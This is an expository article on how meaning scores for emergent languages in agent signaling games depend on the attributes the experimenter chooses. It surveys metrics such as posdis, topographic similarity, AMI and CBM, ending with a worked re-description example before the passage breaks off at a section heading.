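# How emergent-language meaning scores depend on the attributes the experimenter chooses

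## Emergent languages, meaning scores and the attribute list

An emergent language, or protocol, is the mapping from situations to signals that artificial agents develop during training because it helps them succeed at a shared task. The agents are usually neural networks, and the signals are strings of symbols that mean nothing when training begins. To work out what the strings mean after training, many researchers compute a meaning score, which rates how well the symbols or messages line up with an attribute list. This list contains the properties and values the researcher uses to describe the world, such as colour (red, blue) and shape (circle, square). Because the researcher chooses the list, a protocol that divides the world differently can score near zero even if it works well for the agents.

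Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, trained two networks to communicate about coloured shapes. One network saw a computer-generated picture of a single object, in one of eight colours and five shapes, somewhere on a coloured floor, and sent a message. The other saw the same picture next to a different one and had to use the message to pick the right one. It chose correctly about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then described every scene by floor colour, object colour, shape and location, and compared these descriptions with the messages using topographic similarity. This score is high when similar objects get similar messages, and its maximum is 1. The messages scored 0.006. The researchers concluded that the messages did not reflect the objects' attributes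 and were therefore harder to interpret.

Something in those messages still let the second network tell two pictures apart, but the score doesn't show what it was. It may not have been anything a person would name. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that agents in a similar game with photographs could succeed with only two symbols by comparing the average brightness of patches in the two images.

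### The signaling game

The game those networks played goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in *Convention* (1969) how words can have conventional meanings when nobody met to agree on them. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) explains Lewis's model through the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see how the British army is coming, but he can only hang lanterns in the tower for Paul Revere, who cannot see the army but can organise the defence. One lantern means an attack by land, and two mean an attack by sea. Both men want the same outcome, and neither can do better by changing only his half of the code.

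The reverse code would have worked equally well, which makes the code a convention in Lewis's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises this sense as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Lewis's players were rational and knew a good deal about each other, but the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in 1996 that natural selection can produce the same kind of code in organisms with little or no psychology. Trial-and-error learning can also produce it.

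Neural networks learn by trial and error of this sort. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, describe a common form of the game, in which one round runs as follows:

1. The sender, the agent that observes something, receives an input such as a picture of a red square.
2. The sender produces a message, a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary.
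3. The receiver, the agent that acts on the message, gets the message together with a handful of candidate objects. One of them is what the sender observed and the rest are distractors.
4. The receiver picks a candidate.
5. Both agents earn a reward if the pick is right. A training algorithm then adjusts the two networks so that behaviour which earned a reward becomes more likely.

Some researchers leave out the candidates and have the receiver rebuild the sender's input from the message alone.

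No step in the sequence fixes what a symbol means. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) shows how meaning arises anyway, using a simple model in which the sender has one urn for each state of the world, and the balls in each urn stand for messages. The sender draws a ball to choose a message, and the receiver chooses its action in a similar way. At first the draws are close to random. When a draw leads to the right action, both agents earn a reward and the same choices become more likely next time, until a message and a state reliably go together. Which message ends up with which state depends largely on chance in the early rounds.

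The reward depends only on whether the receiver picks correctly, so the sender isn't penalized for using one message for several situations if the receiver still succeeds. This is why a protocol can be so hard to decode afterwards. Lazaridou and Baroni compare decoding to linguistic fieldwork with "an alien race", with no guarantee that the universals of human communication apply.

Lewis's game has changed little. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications in *Emergent Language* and credited the game with shaping the field, which grew quickly between 2016 and 2018. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still uses the game to test a new method of interpretation.

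### Worlds made of attributes and values

To score a protocol, a researcher needs to know what the agents could talk about. The easiest way to know this is to build the world from a list of attributes. In this attribute-value world, every object is a combination of values, one for each attribute, and those values describe the object completely.

Take a world with two colours and two shapes, hence four objects. Here are two languages that a sender might develop for it:

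| Object | Colour-then-shape language | Codebook |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | A C | K |
| red square | A D | N |
| blue circle | B C | M |
| blue square | B D | L |

In the colour-then-shape language, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The codebook has one unrelated symbol for each object. A receiver that has learned either language can identify every object, so both earn the full reward. Researchers design most meaning scores to rate the colour-then-shape language far above the codebook. Languages can also be orderly in ways this table does not show, and a simple recoding of colour and shape can reduce a perfectly regular language's score to zero.

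Real experiments use larger worlds of the same kind. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used 64 objects, which combined four colours, four shapes and four line styles. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) varied the number of attributes from two to four and the number of values from four to 100. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) also defines its game by attributes and values, so the set-up is still in use.

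The attributes in such a world can be named in more than one way. Chaabouni and colleagues remark that theirs could be read as colour and shape, or equally as the slots of a simple sentence, with an agent ("dog") and an action ("barking"). The networks receive only numbers. The design does fix how those numbers are divided into separate attributes, but the researcher chooses that division too.

### Four places where the researcher's attributes enter

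The attribute list is easiest to notice in the formula for a score, but it can enter an experiment well before anyone computes one.

The attribute list may already be built into the format of the input. Chaabouni and colleagues give the sender a row of numbers divided into blocks, one for each attribute, with a single 1 in each block to mark the value. A network with this input does not have to discover that colour and shape are separate things. Raw images give it far less help. In their first study, Lazaridou and colleagues described objects such as cats and sofas by 573 yes-or-no attributes that people had assigned to them (has a tail, is black), and in their second they used the pixels of the coloured shapes. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) uses the same two kinds of input. Pixel input still reflects a person's choice of attributes, because whoever wrote the program that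 draws the scenes decided that colour, shape, floor and position would vary.

The experimenter's choice of attributes can also enter through the task and its reward. In the game of Kottur and colleagues, one agent sees an object and the other is told to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and style. The agents exchange messages, and the reward depends on whether the questioner ends up with the right pair of values, so they cannot succeed without conveying those attributes in some form. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, likewise pick out the target objects by rules such as "red triangle", so the sender has to convey a rule that the researchers composed from their own list. By contrast, in a game where the receiver only has to choose between two pictures, any difference between them will do. If the pictures usually differ in brightness, the agents may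 never need to convey shape.

The experimenter's choice of attributes also enters after training, through the labels used for scoring. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained agents on photographs of 463 kinds of object. They then checked whether objects that shared a symbol also shared one of 20 categories, such as weapon or mammal, taken from an earlier psychology study. The reward had not involved those categories. The score in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) is high only if each concept on the researchers' list, such as "red" or "paint", has a symbol to itself. Carmeli and colleagues state this dependence as a limitation of their method, which needs correctly labelled data and a finite set of concepts. A practical advantage of these labels over the other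 entry points is that researchers can replace them and rescore the same messages without retraining.

Studies with human judges also depend on the researcher's choices, because the judges can notice anything in an image but answer only the question they are given. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni also trained a sender to label images with ordinary object names, which tied its symbols to English words. They then showed people one of these words with two pictures and asked which picture was more related to it. In *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026), seven participants looked at symbols and images from models that handle both pictures and text, and chose the intended target from options that the researchers had named. In either study, a judge who noticed that a symbol goes with, say, strong horizontal lines would have had no way to report it. The user study in *Emergent Discrete Communication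 in Semantic Spaces* (2021) is closer to the game itself, because people took the receiver's place and interpreted messages from trained agents, but the researcher still decided which images they saw.

We can learn more from a low score when the attribute list determines the agents' input and reward as well as the scoring. Chaabouni and colleagues use one list for all three. Their agents received the attributes separately and had to return them separately, so we can infer something definite about how the agents encoded the information from a mismatch between messages and attributes. In the game with coloured shapes, the list shaped the scenes and the score but not the reward, so the agents had no particular reason to prefer the researchers' four attributes to any other difference between two pictures. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues seem to have recognised this difficulty, since they note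 that objects "can be conceptualized in indefinitely many ways".

### Three claims behind a low score

The general problem is one of construct validity, a term that Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. It concerns whether a score measures the property that its users say it measures, which is in doubt whenever nobody can observe the property directly. For example, an anxiety questionnaire may give repeatable numbers and still mostly record how willing people are to complain. *Construct validity*, a glossary entry from the open-science training project FORRT, also applies the term to whole studies, where it concerns how far the particular people, settings and measures justify a conclusion about the broader thing under study.

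Researchers who study emergent languages often say they are measuring compositionality, meaning that the meaning of a whole message follows from the meanings of its parts. Boldt and Mortensen object that this definition is underspecified. It does not settle whether the meaning lies in the sender's use of a message or in the receiver's interpretation, and it sets no limit on how the parts may combine. Researchers who settle these points differently will need different scores.

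Readers tend to draw three conclusions from a low score: that the symbols do not follow the attributes on the list, that the protocol has no structure, and that people could not understand it. Only the first is close to what the researcher computed. The second is much broader, because it covers every way of describing the situations and combining symbols, including those no one has tried. The third concerns whether the protocol is intelligible, meaning that people can learn to predict in which situations the sender will use a message and how the receiver will respond. That depends partly on who the people are and how much time and help they get.

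Structure and intelligibility also do not always occur together. The codebook in the table above has no internal structure, yet anyone could memorise it in a minute. Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, describes regular ways of building messages that networks learn easily but people do not recognise as regular. Perkins argues that current scores "implicitly target human compositionality", so they count such languages as having no structure.

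The literature often treats interpretability and compositionality as the same property. Kottur and colleagues write that most of the languages their agents invented were effective but "decidedly *not* interpretable or compositional". Those languages also failed on objects with new combinations of attributes, which is evidence about their structure that a mismatch with an attribute list could not provide. Kottur and colleagues also came close to testing intelligibility. They could translate the symbols of only one language, and they used that translation to predict what the agents would say about an object outside the training set. Carmeli and colleagues go further and count a protocol as compositional only if its words map to concepts of natural language. Under that definition, no experiment could show that a structured protocol with unfamiliar concepts is compositional.

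The habit continues in recent work. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) describes a protocol as "opaque" and poorly aligned with features that people had chosen, although a simple classifier could predict an agent's situation from the symbols better than chance. The mismatch with the chosen features is not enough to show that the protocol is opaque, which would need separate evidence.

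A low score under one attribute list therefore does not settle whether a protocol has structure or whether people could understand it, and each question needs its own test. A single protocol that scores low under one list but is regular under another is enough to refute the inference from a low score to "no structure". Testing whether people could understand a protocol requires people to try to learn it and then predict what the agents will do, so a better formula will not help much.

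## How each score uses the attribute list

A researcher computes a meaning score from a record of which message the sender used for each object and a description of each object based on the attribute list. The formulas use different amounts of that description. Some use the way the list groups values into attributes, such as red and blue under colour. Others use only the separate values, or only a label for each object as a whole. This difference mostly determines how much a score can change when somebody rewrites the list.

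Several of the formulas use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) is our uncertainty about X before we observe it, which is one bit for a fair coin and two bits for four equally likely objects. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the part of that uncertainty that knowing Y removes. In the earlier world of red and blue circles and squares, suppose all four objects are equally common. In the colour-then-shape language, the first symbol (A for red, B for blue) has one bit of mutual information with colour and none with shape. The codebook's single symbol, which is different for every object, has one bit with colour and one bit with shape.

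### Posdis, bosdis and residual entropy

Chaabouni and colleagues designed positional disentanglement (posdis) for languages in which each position in the message has its own subject, as in "yellow triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape:

$$\text{posdis}=\frac{1}{c_{len}}\sum_{j=1}^{c_{len}}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here c_len is the number of positions in a message and s_j is the symbol at position j. The attribute a₁ʲ shares the most information with that symbol, and a₂ʲ shares the second most. The score divides the difference between these two amounts of information by the symbol's entropy, H(s_j), then averages the result over all positions where the symbol varies. A language scores 1 if the symbol at every position is fully explained by one attribute and independent of the others. The colour-then-shape language therefore scores 1,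 and the codebook scores 0 because its symbol is as informative about shape as about colour.

The attribute list and its grouping of values affect the score through a₁ʲ and a₂ʲ. In the colour-then-shape language, the first symbol is exactly as informative about "is it red?" as about "is it blue?". Treating such values as separate attributes in the formula would leave no gap and give a perfect language a score of 0.

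Two trained languages from the same study show how the formula works. Both used three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes of 100 values each, so a position needed mutual information of about 4.6 (in natural-log units) with an attribute to identify its value completely. In the first language, the third position had mutual information of 4.44 with one attribute and 0.13 with the other, and the second position showed the reverse pattern. The first position was mixed, at 1.10 and 2.01, which helped lower posdis to 0.70. In the second language, every position was mixed (the third had 2.16 and 1.77), and posdis was 0.05.

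Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) has the same form but disregards order:

$$\text{bosdis}=\frac{1}{c_{voc}}\sum_{j=1}^{c_{voc}}\frac{I(n_j;a_1^j)-I(n_j;a_2^j)}{H(n_j)}$$

The sum now runs over the c_voc symbols in the vocabulary, and n_j is the number of times symbol j occurs in a message. The value is high only if each symbol refers to one attribute regardless of its position, just as "dogs" means the same thing in "dogs and cats" and "cats and dogs".

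Chaabouni and colleagues wrote miniature languages to show how far posdis and bosdis can diverge. In one, the first two symbols together encoded the first attribute, and the third symbol encoded the second. Posdis was 1, but bosdis was 0.42 because the same symbols had different meanings in different positions. In another, each symbol belonged to a single attribute but its position in the message varied, so bosdis was 1 and posdis was 0.43. Both languages gave every object its own message.

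Posdis examines one position at a time, which causes trouble when a single symbol is too small to carry a value. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, trained networks to describe six attributes of ten values each in strings of zeros and ones. One binary digit cannot distinguish ten values, so a regular language has to spend several digits on each attribute. Their score, residual entropy, therefore allows for groups of positions:

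$$\text{RE}=\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{H(C_i\mid z[p_i])}{H(C_i)}$$

N is the number of attributes, C_i is the value of attribute i, and p is a way of dividing the message positions among the attributes. The symbols in the positions that p assigns to attribute i are written z[p_i]. The fraction is the share of uncertainty about the attribute that remains after we read only those symbols. Lower scores are better, and 0 means that some division of the message lets us read every attribute from its own group of positions. The score depends on the attribute list through the C_i.

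Finding the minimum over p takes a lot of computation. With five attributes and 20 positions there are 5²⁰ assignments, about 95 trillion, so Perkins replaced the search with a looser approximation. Posdis does not require this search.

Residual entropy can also mislead when messages are very short or very long. Six attributes with ten values each make a million objects, and 20 binary digits are enough to give each object its own string. But residual entropy can reach 0 only if each attribute has its own group of digits. Each of the six groups needs four digits, which makes 24, so no language with 20-digit messages can reach 0. Redundancy can instead make the score too good. Suppose the codebook's sender writes its symbol twice, so that a red circle is K K. We can then read the colour from the first K and the shape from the second, so residual entropy is 0, its best value, although neither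 symbol stands for a colour or a shape. Posdis for this doubled codebook is still 0, its worst value.

### Purity and adjusted mutual information

Cluster purity is the simplest of the scores. The researcher puts all objects that received the same symbol into one cluster, finds the most common class in each cluster, and counts the objects that belong to it:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\max_{j}\,n_{kj}$$

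N is now the number of objects, and n_kj is the number of objects with symbol k that belong to class j. The attribute list supplies the classes, which may be the values of one attribute or, as in the photograph study of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, categories such as weapon and mammal. Purity is 1 when no symbol covers objects from two classes. A sender can achieve this by giving every object a different symbol, so the codebook has a purity of 1 whatever the classes are. A purity score needs to be compared with the purity of random clusters of the same sizes.

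Adjusted mutual information (AMI) has such a baseline built in. Carmeli and colleagues give it as

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I(M;L)-E}{\max\{H(M),\,H(L)\}-E}$$

M stands for the messages and L for the label phrases, such as "red triangle". E is the mutual information we would expect from randomly shuffling the messages among the phrases while keeping the frequency of each message and phrase. AMI is 1 when messages and phrases match one to one, and about 0 when the pairing is no better than chance.

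The attribute list enters only through L, and the formula depends only on which phrases are identical, so "red triangle" and "red square" are just two different labels. AMI therefore gives the codebook and the colour-then-shape language the same perfect 1, provided each object appears often enough in the sample. A re-description, a one-to-one change to another attribute list, doesn't change AMI if the phrases describe the objects completely, because it renames every label and keeps all the counts the same. If the phrases mention only some attributes, the new list may group the objects differently and AMI can change.

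When almost every message in the sample is unique, the correction for chance pushes AMI to near 0, even if the agents communicate well. Shuffling unique messages does not change the mutual information, so the numerator falls to 0. In an experiment by Carmeli and colleagues, a pair of agents picked out the right objects with 99.1% accuracy while producing 1,000 different messages in 1,000 rounds, and their AMI was 0.000.

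In *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022) separate two kinds of failure that AMI merges. They use two related scores, both of which treat each message as a whole and ignore its internal structure. Consistency, 1 − H(M|C)/H(M), falls when the sender uses several messages for one concept C. Effectiveness, 1 − H(C|M)/H(C), falls when one message covers several concepts.

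### Topographic similarity and tree reconstruction error

Topographic similarity (topsim), which is high when similar objects get similar messages, works on pairs of objects. For every pair, the researcher measures how different the two objects are and how different their messages are, and then correlates the two lists of distances by rank:

$$\text{topsim}=\rho\big(\{d_{obj}(x_i,x_j)\},\ \{d_{msg}(m_i,m_j)\}\big)$$

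Here x_i is an object, m_i is its message and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The message distance d_msg is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one message into the other.

The attribute list enters through d_obj, because someone has to decide how similar two objects are. Chaabouni and colleagues count the attributes on which two objects have the same value. This makes sizes 1 and 2 as different as sizes 1 and 100, which suits categories such as shape but loses information when the values are quantities. Carmeli and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the vectors that represent the objects. When those vectors contain one block per attribute, with a single 1 in each block and 0s elsewhere, cosine similarity equals the share of matching attributes and so ranks the pairs identically. Other vectors may give a different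 ranking. Carmeli and colleagues remark that topsim needs no reference language, but the vectors then serve as the attribute list, however they were produced.

Even a small extension of the list involves deciding what counts as similar. Ohmer and colleagues used a game in which the sender sometimes had to convey "a circle, whatever its colour". For topsim, posdis and bosdis, they coded "colour irrelevant" as one more colour value, so two concepts that both leave the colour open count as agreeing on colour, just as two red ones do.

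Topsim also depends on how many symbols a language uses for each attribute. The miniature language with a posdis of 1 had a topsim of only 0.82, because changing its first attribute could alter two symbols and changing its second could alter only one. Chaabouni and colleagues consider this difference irrelevant to compositionality. They also found that topsim and bosdis fell as they gave their agents longer messages or larger vocabularies, so comparing scores from studies that differ in either is risky.

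Tree reconstruction error (TRE) goes furthest in spelling out what a regular language would be. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, tries to rebuild the sender's messages from parts and measures how badly the attempt fails:

$$\text{TRE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta\big(f(x_i),\hat f(d_i)\big)$$

For each object x_i, the sender produces a message f(x_i), and the researcher supplies a derivation d_i, a bracketed description such as ⟨red, circle⟩. The computer assigns one vector to each value in the descriptions, then combines the vectors for "red" and "circle" by a composition rule to get a reconstructed message f̂(d_i). It adjusts the vectors to minimize the total distance δ between the real and reconstructed messages. The remaining distance is the error, so lower values are better and 0 is perfect, with no fixed upper limit.

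The attribute list enters the score through the derivations, which can hold more than a list. In the communication game that Andreas studied, each message concerned two objects, so the derivation also recorded which colour went with which shape. The choice of composition rule matters just as much. For this game, Andreas used Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the two vectors and A and B are matrices that the computer fits along with them. This rule can move symbols to other positions but cannot turn one symbol into another. Under this rule, the sum for red circle plus the sum for blue square must equal the sum for red square plus the sum for blue circle. The messages of the colour-then-shape language satisfy this equation, but the codebook's four unrelated symbols do not, so the codebook still has some error.

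TRE is worthless if the experimenter can choose any composition rule. Andreas proves that if every object has its own derivation, some rule always brings the error to 0, since the rule can list the right message for each combination. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) found that TRE was low even for random messages when they used a small neural network as the composition rule.

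A sender that always sends the same message can also have a low TRE, because a constant message is easy to rebuild. Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents and found many such low-error languages, but these agents did poorly at the task. TRE is therefore hard to interpret without the agents' success rate.

### Context independence and concept best matching

The remaining two scores try to pair individual symbols with individual values. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* introduced context independence (CI), which is high if each value on the list has one symbol and that symbol has no other use:

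$$\text{CI}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}p(v^c\mid c)\;p(c\mid v^c),\qquad v^c=\arg\max_{v}p(c\mid v)$$

CI is calculated over a list C of concepts, which are single values such as "red". For each concept c, the researcher finds vᶜ, the symbol v for which the probability of c given v is highest. The score multiplies the probability of vᶜ given c by the probability of c given vᶜ, then averages these products over the list. Unlike posdis, CI does not use the fact that red and blue are both colours.

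One language in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* had a CI of 0.74. The agents had to collect one, two or three objects of a given colour. The symbol 8 always meant blue, but for three blue objects the sender usually sent 9, so the first probability for "blue" fell below 1. Synonyms lower the score even if the receiver understands both.

The original study estimated the probabilities with IBM Model 1, a machine-translation algorithm that infers from paired sentences which word corresponds to which. Korbak and colleagues instead count how often a symbol and a concept occur together. In the four-object world, co-occurrence gives the codebook a CI of 0.5, because K is used only for red objects and half of them get it. The alignment algorithm would divide K equally between "red" and "circle" and give 0.25. Such floors are lower in larger worlds. In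 the original study, a sender that used a fixed but random sequence for each task scored 0.09 to 0.17, while the trained agents scored 0.29 to 0.62. CI also depends on the number of symbols and concepts, so the researchers warn against comparing set-ups in which these differ. When they added other kinds of task, such as painting objects, they kept only colours and numbers on the scoring list to make the comparison fair.

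Carmeli and colleagues turned the same idea into a translation table with concept best matching (CBM). Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the sender's messages and the label phrase for each round, and split the phrases into concepts ("red", "triangle").
2. Draw a graph with the sender's words on one side and the concepts on the other. The weight q_e of the edge between a word and a concept is the number of times the word appeared in a message when the concept was in the phrase.
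3. Choose a set B of edges with the greatest total weight, such that no word and no concept belongs to two of them. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this set efficiently.
4. Divide the total weight by a normaliser Q.

$$\text{CBM}=\frac{1}{Q}\max_{B}\sum_{e\in B}q_e,\qquad Q=\sum_{i}\max(m_i,l_i)$$

In round i, m_i is the number of words in the message and l_i is the number of concepts in the phrase. The attribute list supplies one side of the graph and also affects the normaliser through l_i.

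If each of our four objects appears once, the colour-then-shape language has edges of weight 2 between A and red, B and blue, C and circle, and D and square. All the others have weight 1 or less. The best match has a total of 8, Q is 4 × 2 = 8, and CBM is 1. In the codebook every edge has weight 1, so the best match has a total of 4 and CBM is 0.5. With ten colours and ten shapes the codebook would score only 0.1, so here too a score from a tiny world means little by itself.

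The normaliser also limits a language's score when messages and phrases differ in length. If the phrases contain four concepts and the sender may use only one word, no language can score above 0.25. The same limit applies if the sender uses four different words for a one-concept phrase. Carmeli and colleagues report a CBM of 0.152 for agents with one-word messages and four-concept phrases, which is low, but the maximum in that setting is 0.25.

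Their main experiments used two games with rules such as "red triangle". SHAPE consists of images with 17 concepts: five shapes, six colours, and three positions in each direction. THING is an artificial world of 100,000 objects with five attributes of ten values each, for 50 concepts in total. Agents communicated over one of two channels. With Gumbel-softmax, they choose each word from a fixed vocabulary, and a smooth approximation makes this choice trainable. With quantisation, each word is a short string of binary digits, which allowed 32 words in SHAPE and 64 in THING.

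| Game and rule length | Channel | Accuracy | Topsim | AMI | CBM | Ambiguity | Paraphrase | Unmatched concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE, 1 concept | Gumbel-softmax | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| SHAPE, 1 concept | Quantised | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 |
| SHAPE, 4 concepts | Gumbel-softmax | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.01 |
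| SHAPE, 4 concepts | Quantised | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0 |
| THING, 1 concept | Gumbel-softmax | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.55 |
| THING, 1 concept | Quantised | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| THING, 4 concepts | Gumbel-softmax | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.28 |
| THING, 4 concepts | Quantised | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 |

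Ambiguity is the rate at which a word occurs with a concept other than its match, and paraphrase is the rate of words that have no match. These two rates and CBM add up to 1, apart from rounding. Unmatched concepts are those left without a word. Most of the gap between CBM and 1 comes from ambiguity, in some cases because the sender used fewer words than there were concepts. For example, with one-concept rules in THING, the Gumbel-softmax sender used only 18 different words for 50 concepts.

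The names of these rates imply that the researcher's concepts are the right ones. If a sender used one word for everything in the left half of a picture, and the list had separate entries for left, middle and right, CBM would count the word as ambiguous, even though a person who learned it might not.

CBM needs gold label phrases for scoring but not for training. Gold labels are labels known to be correct. Carmeli and colleagues found that small samples inflate CBM and that the score stabilizes above about 500 rounds.

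### How far the scores agree

Chaabouni and colleagues computed three of the scores for every language their agents successfully learned. The Spearman correlation was 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.38 between topsim and bosdis, and 0.31 between posdis and bosdis. The researchers found this reassuring because all three correlations were statistically significant and posdis, as the most specific measure, should differ most from topsim. But with a correlation of 0.08, a language's rank on topsim is almost no help in predicting its rank on posdis, even though both scores used the same messages and attribute list.

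AMI and CBM agree better, with Pearson correlations of 0.70 in SHAPE and 0.79 in THING. But topsim can rank languages in the opposite order from these two scores. With one-concept rules in THING, the quantised language has a much higher CBM (0.73 against 0.38) but a much lower topsim (0.07 against 0.45).

These scores are still in use. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, evaluated a new training method with AMI, posdis, bosdis, CI and CBM, and left out topsim, residual entropy and TRE. Their agents first learn words for single concepts and then combine these words to describe new objects. Besides SHAPE and THING, the games included pictures of two handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of QR codes that encode the same sort of attributes as THING (QRC). After both stages of training the results were:

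| Game | Accuracy | AMI | Posdis | Bosdis | CI | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THING | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SHAPE | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| QRC | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The THING language has exactly one word for each concept, but its posdis score is so low that the score alone would suggest almost no structure. The score is low because the sender chooses words by how well they fit the picture, not by attribute, so no position is tied to colour or shape. The QRC row shows the opposite error. Its individual words match almost nothing on the list, but its AMI is high because AMI requires only that whole messages identify whole phrases, which they do almost perfectly.

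The bosdis of 0.26 for MNIST probably comes from how the attribute list groups values. If the attributes are "first digit" and "second digit", a word for 3 is equally informative about both, so the gap in the formula closes even though the word has a clear meaning. The 0.84 for SHAPE may come from the small test set, which contained only 34 of the 270 possible combinations. Colour and shape are bound to be somewhat correlated in so small a sample, so a word for red also carries a little information about shape, and even a perfect language scores below 1.

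We should expect this kind of disagreement from scores that assume different composition rules. According to Perkins, nearly all of them assume that the sender builds a message by stringing together pieces that each stand for one attribute, perhaps in a rearranged order. Korbak and colleagues tested seven scores on hand-written codes for 25 colours and 25 shapes. Some of the codes broke that assumption in a regular way. In one, for example, the sender had a word for "box" and described a circle as "not box". In another, each of the two symbols depended on both colour and shape. Most of the scores detected only the simplest of these patterns, and only TRE with a linear composition rule rated all the regular codes highly.

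The table below compares the scores on the points that matter when the attribute list is in doubt. All the scores also need the messages.

| Score | What the researcher must supply | Does it assume one symbol per attribute value? | Can a re-description change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posdis | Values grouped into attributes | No, but each position should concern one attribute | Yes |
| Bosdis | Values grouped into attributes | No, but each symbol should concern one attribute | Yes |
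| Residual entropy (low is good) | Values grouped into attributes | No, a group of positions may carry one attribute | Yes |
| Purity | One class for each object | No, several symbols may share a class | Only if the classes leave out part of the description |
| AMI | One label phrase for each round | No, but it assumes one message per phrase | Only if the phrases leave out part of the description |
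| Topsim | A distance between objects | No, but it is highest when every attribute takes equally many symbols | Yes, if the distances change rank |
| TRE (low is good) | Derivations, a composition rule and a distance between messages | No, one value may affect several symbols | Yes, unless the composition rule can absorb the change |
| CI | A list of values for each round | Yes | Yes |
| CBM | Gold label phrases split into concepts | Yes | Yes |

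## Scoring the same messages under two attribute lists

A code small enough to check by hand shows how far a re-description can move a score. Take a world of 25 objects made from five colours and five shapes. Number the colours 0 to 4 and the shapes 0 to 4, and write c for an object's colour and s for its shape. For each object the sender transmits two symbols:

$$m_1=(c-s)\bmod 5,\qquad m_2=(c+s)\bmod 5$$

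"Mod 5" means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 5, so the numbers run in a circle: 4 + 1 gives 0, and 0 − 1 gives 4. These are the resulting messages:

| | Shape 0 | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 0 | 0 0 | 4 1 | 3 2 | 2 3 | 1 4 |
| Colour 1 | 1 1 | 0 2 | 4 3 | 3 4 | 2 0 |
| Colour 2 | 2 2 | 1 3 | 0 4 | 4 0 | 3 1 |
| Colour 3 | 3 3 | 2 4 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 4 2 |
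| Colour 4 | 4 4 | 3 0 | 2 1 | 1 2 | 0 3 |

No message occurs twice, so a receiver can identify every object. It could calculate the colour c and shape s from the two symbols. Mod 5, the symbols add up to 2c, and the second minus the first is 2s. Dividing by 2 mod 5 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 2 × 3 = 6 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Hence c = 3(m₁ + m₂) and s = 3(m₂ − m₁), both mod 5. For the message 4 1, this gives colour 0 and shape 1.

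The number of values has to be odd so that we can divide by 2. With four colours and four shapes, the object with colour 0 and shape 0 would get the same message, 0 0, as the object with colour 2 and shape 2, and every other message in use would also cover two objects.

Now describe the same 25 objects by two other attributes, u = c − s and v = c + s, again mod 5. Each combination of colour and shape corresponds to exactly one combination of u and v, so this is a re-description. The objects and messages stay the same, but most of the scores change:

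| Score | Colour and shape | u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Posdis | 0 | 1 |
| Residual entropy (low is good) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Topsim | −0.5 | 1 |
| Context independence, symbols counted separately by position | 0.04 | 1 |
| CBM, symbols counted separately by position | 0.2 | 1 |
| CBM, a symbol counted as the same word in both positions | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bosdis | 0 | 0 |
| AMI, one label per object | 1 | 1 |

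### Why the scores move

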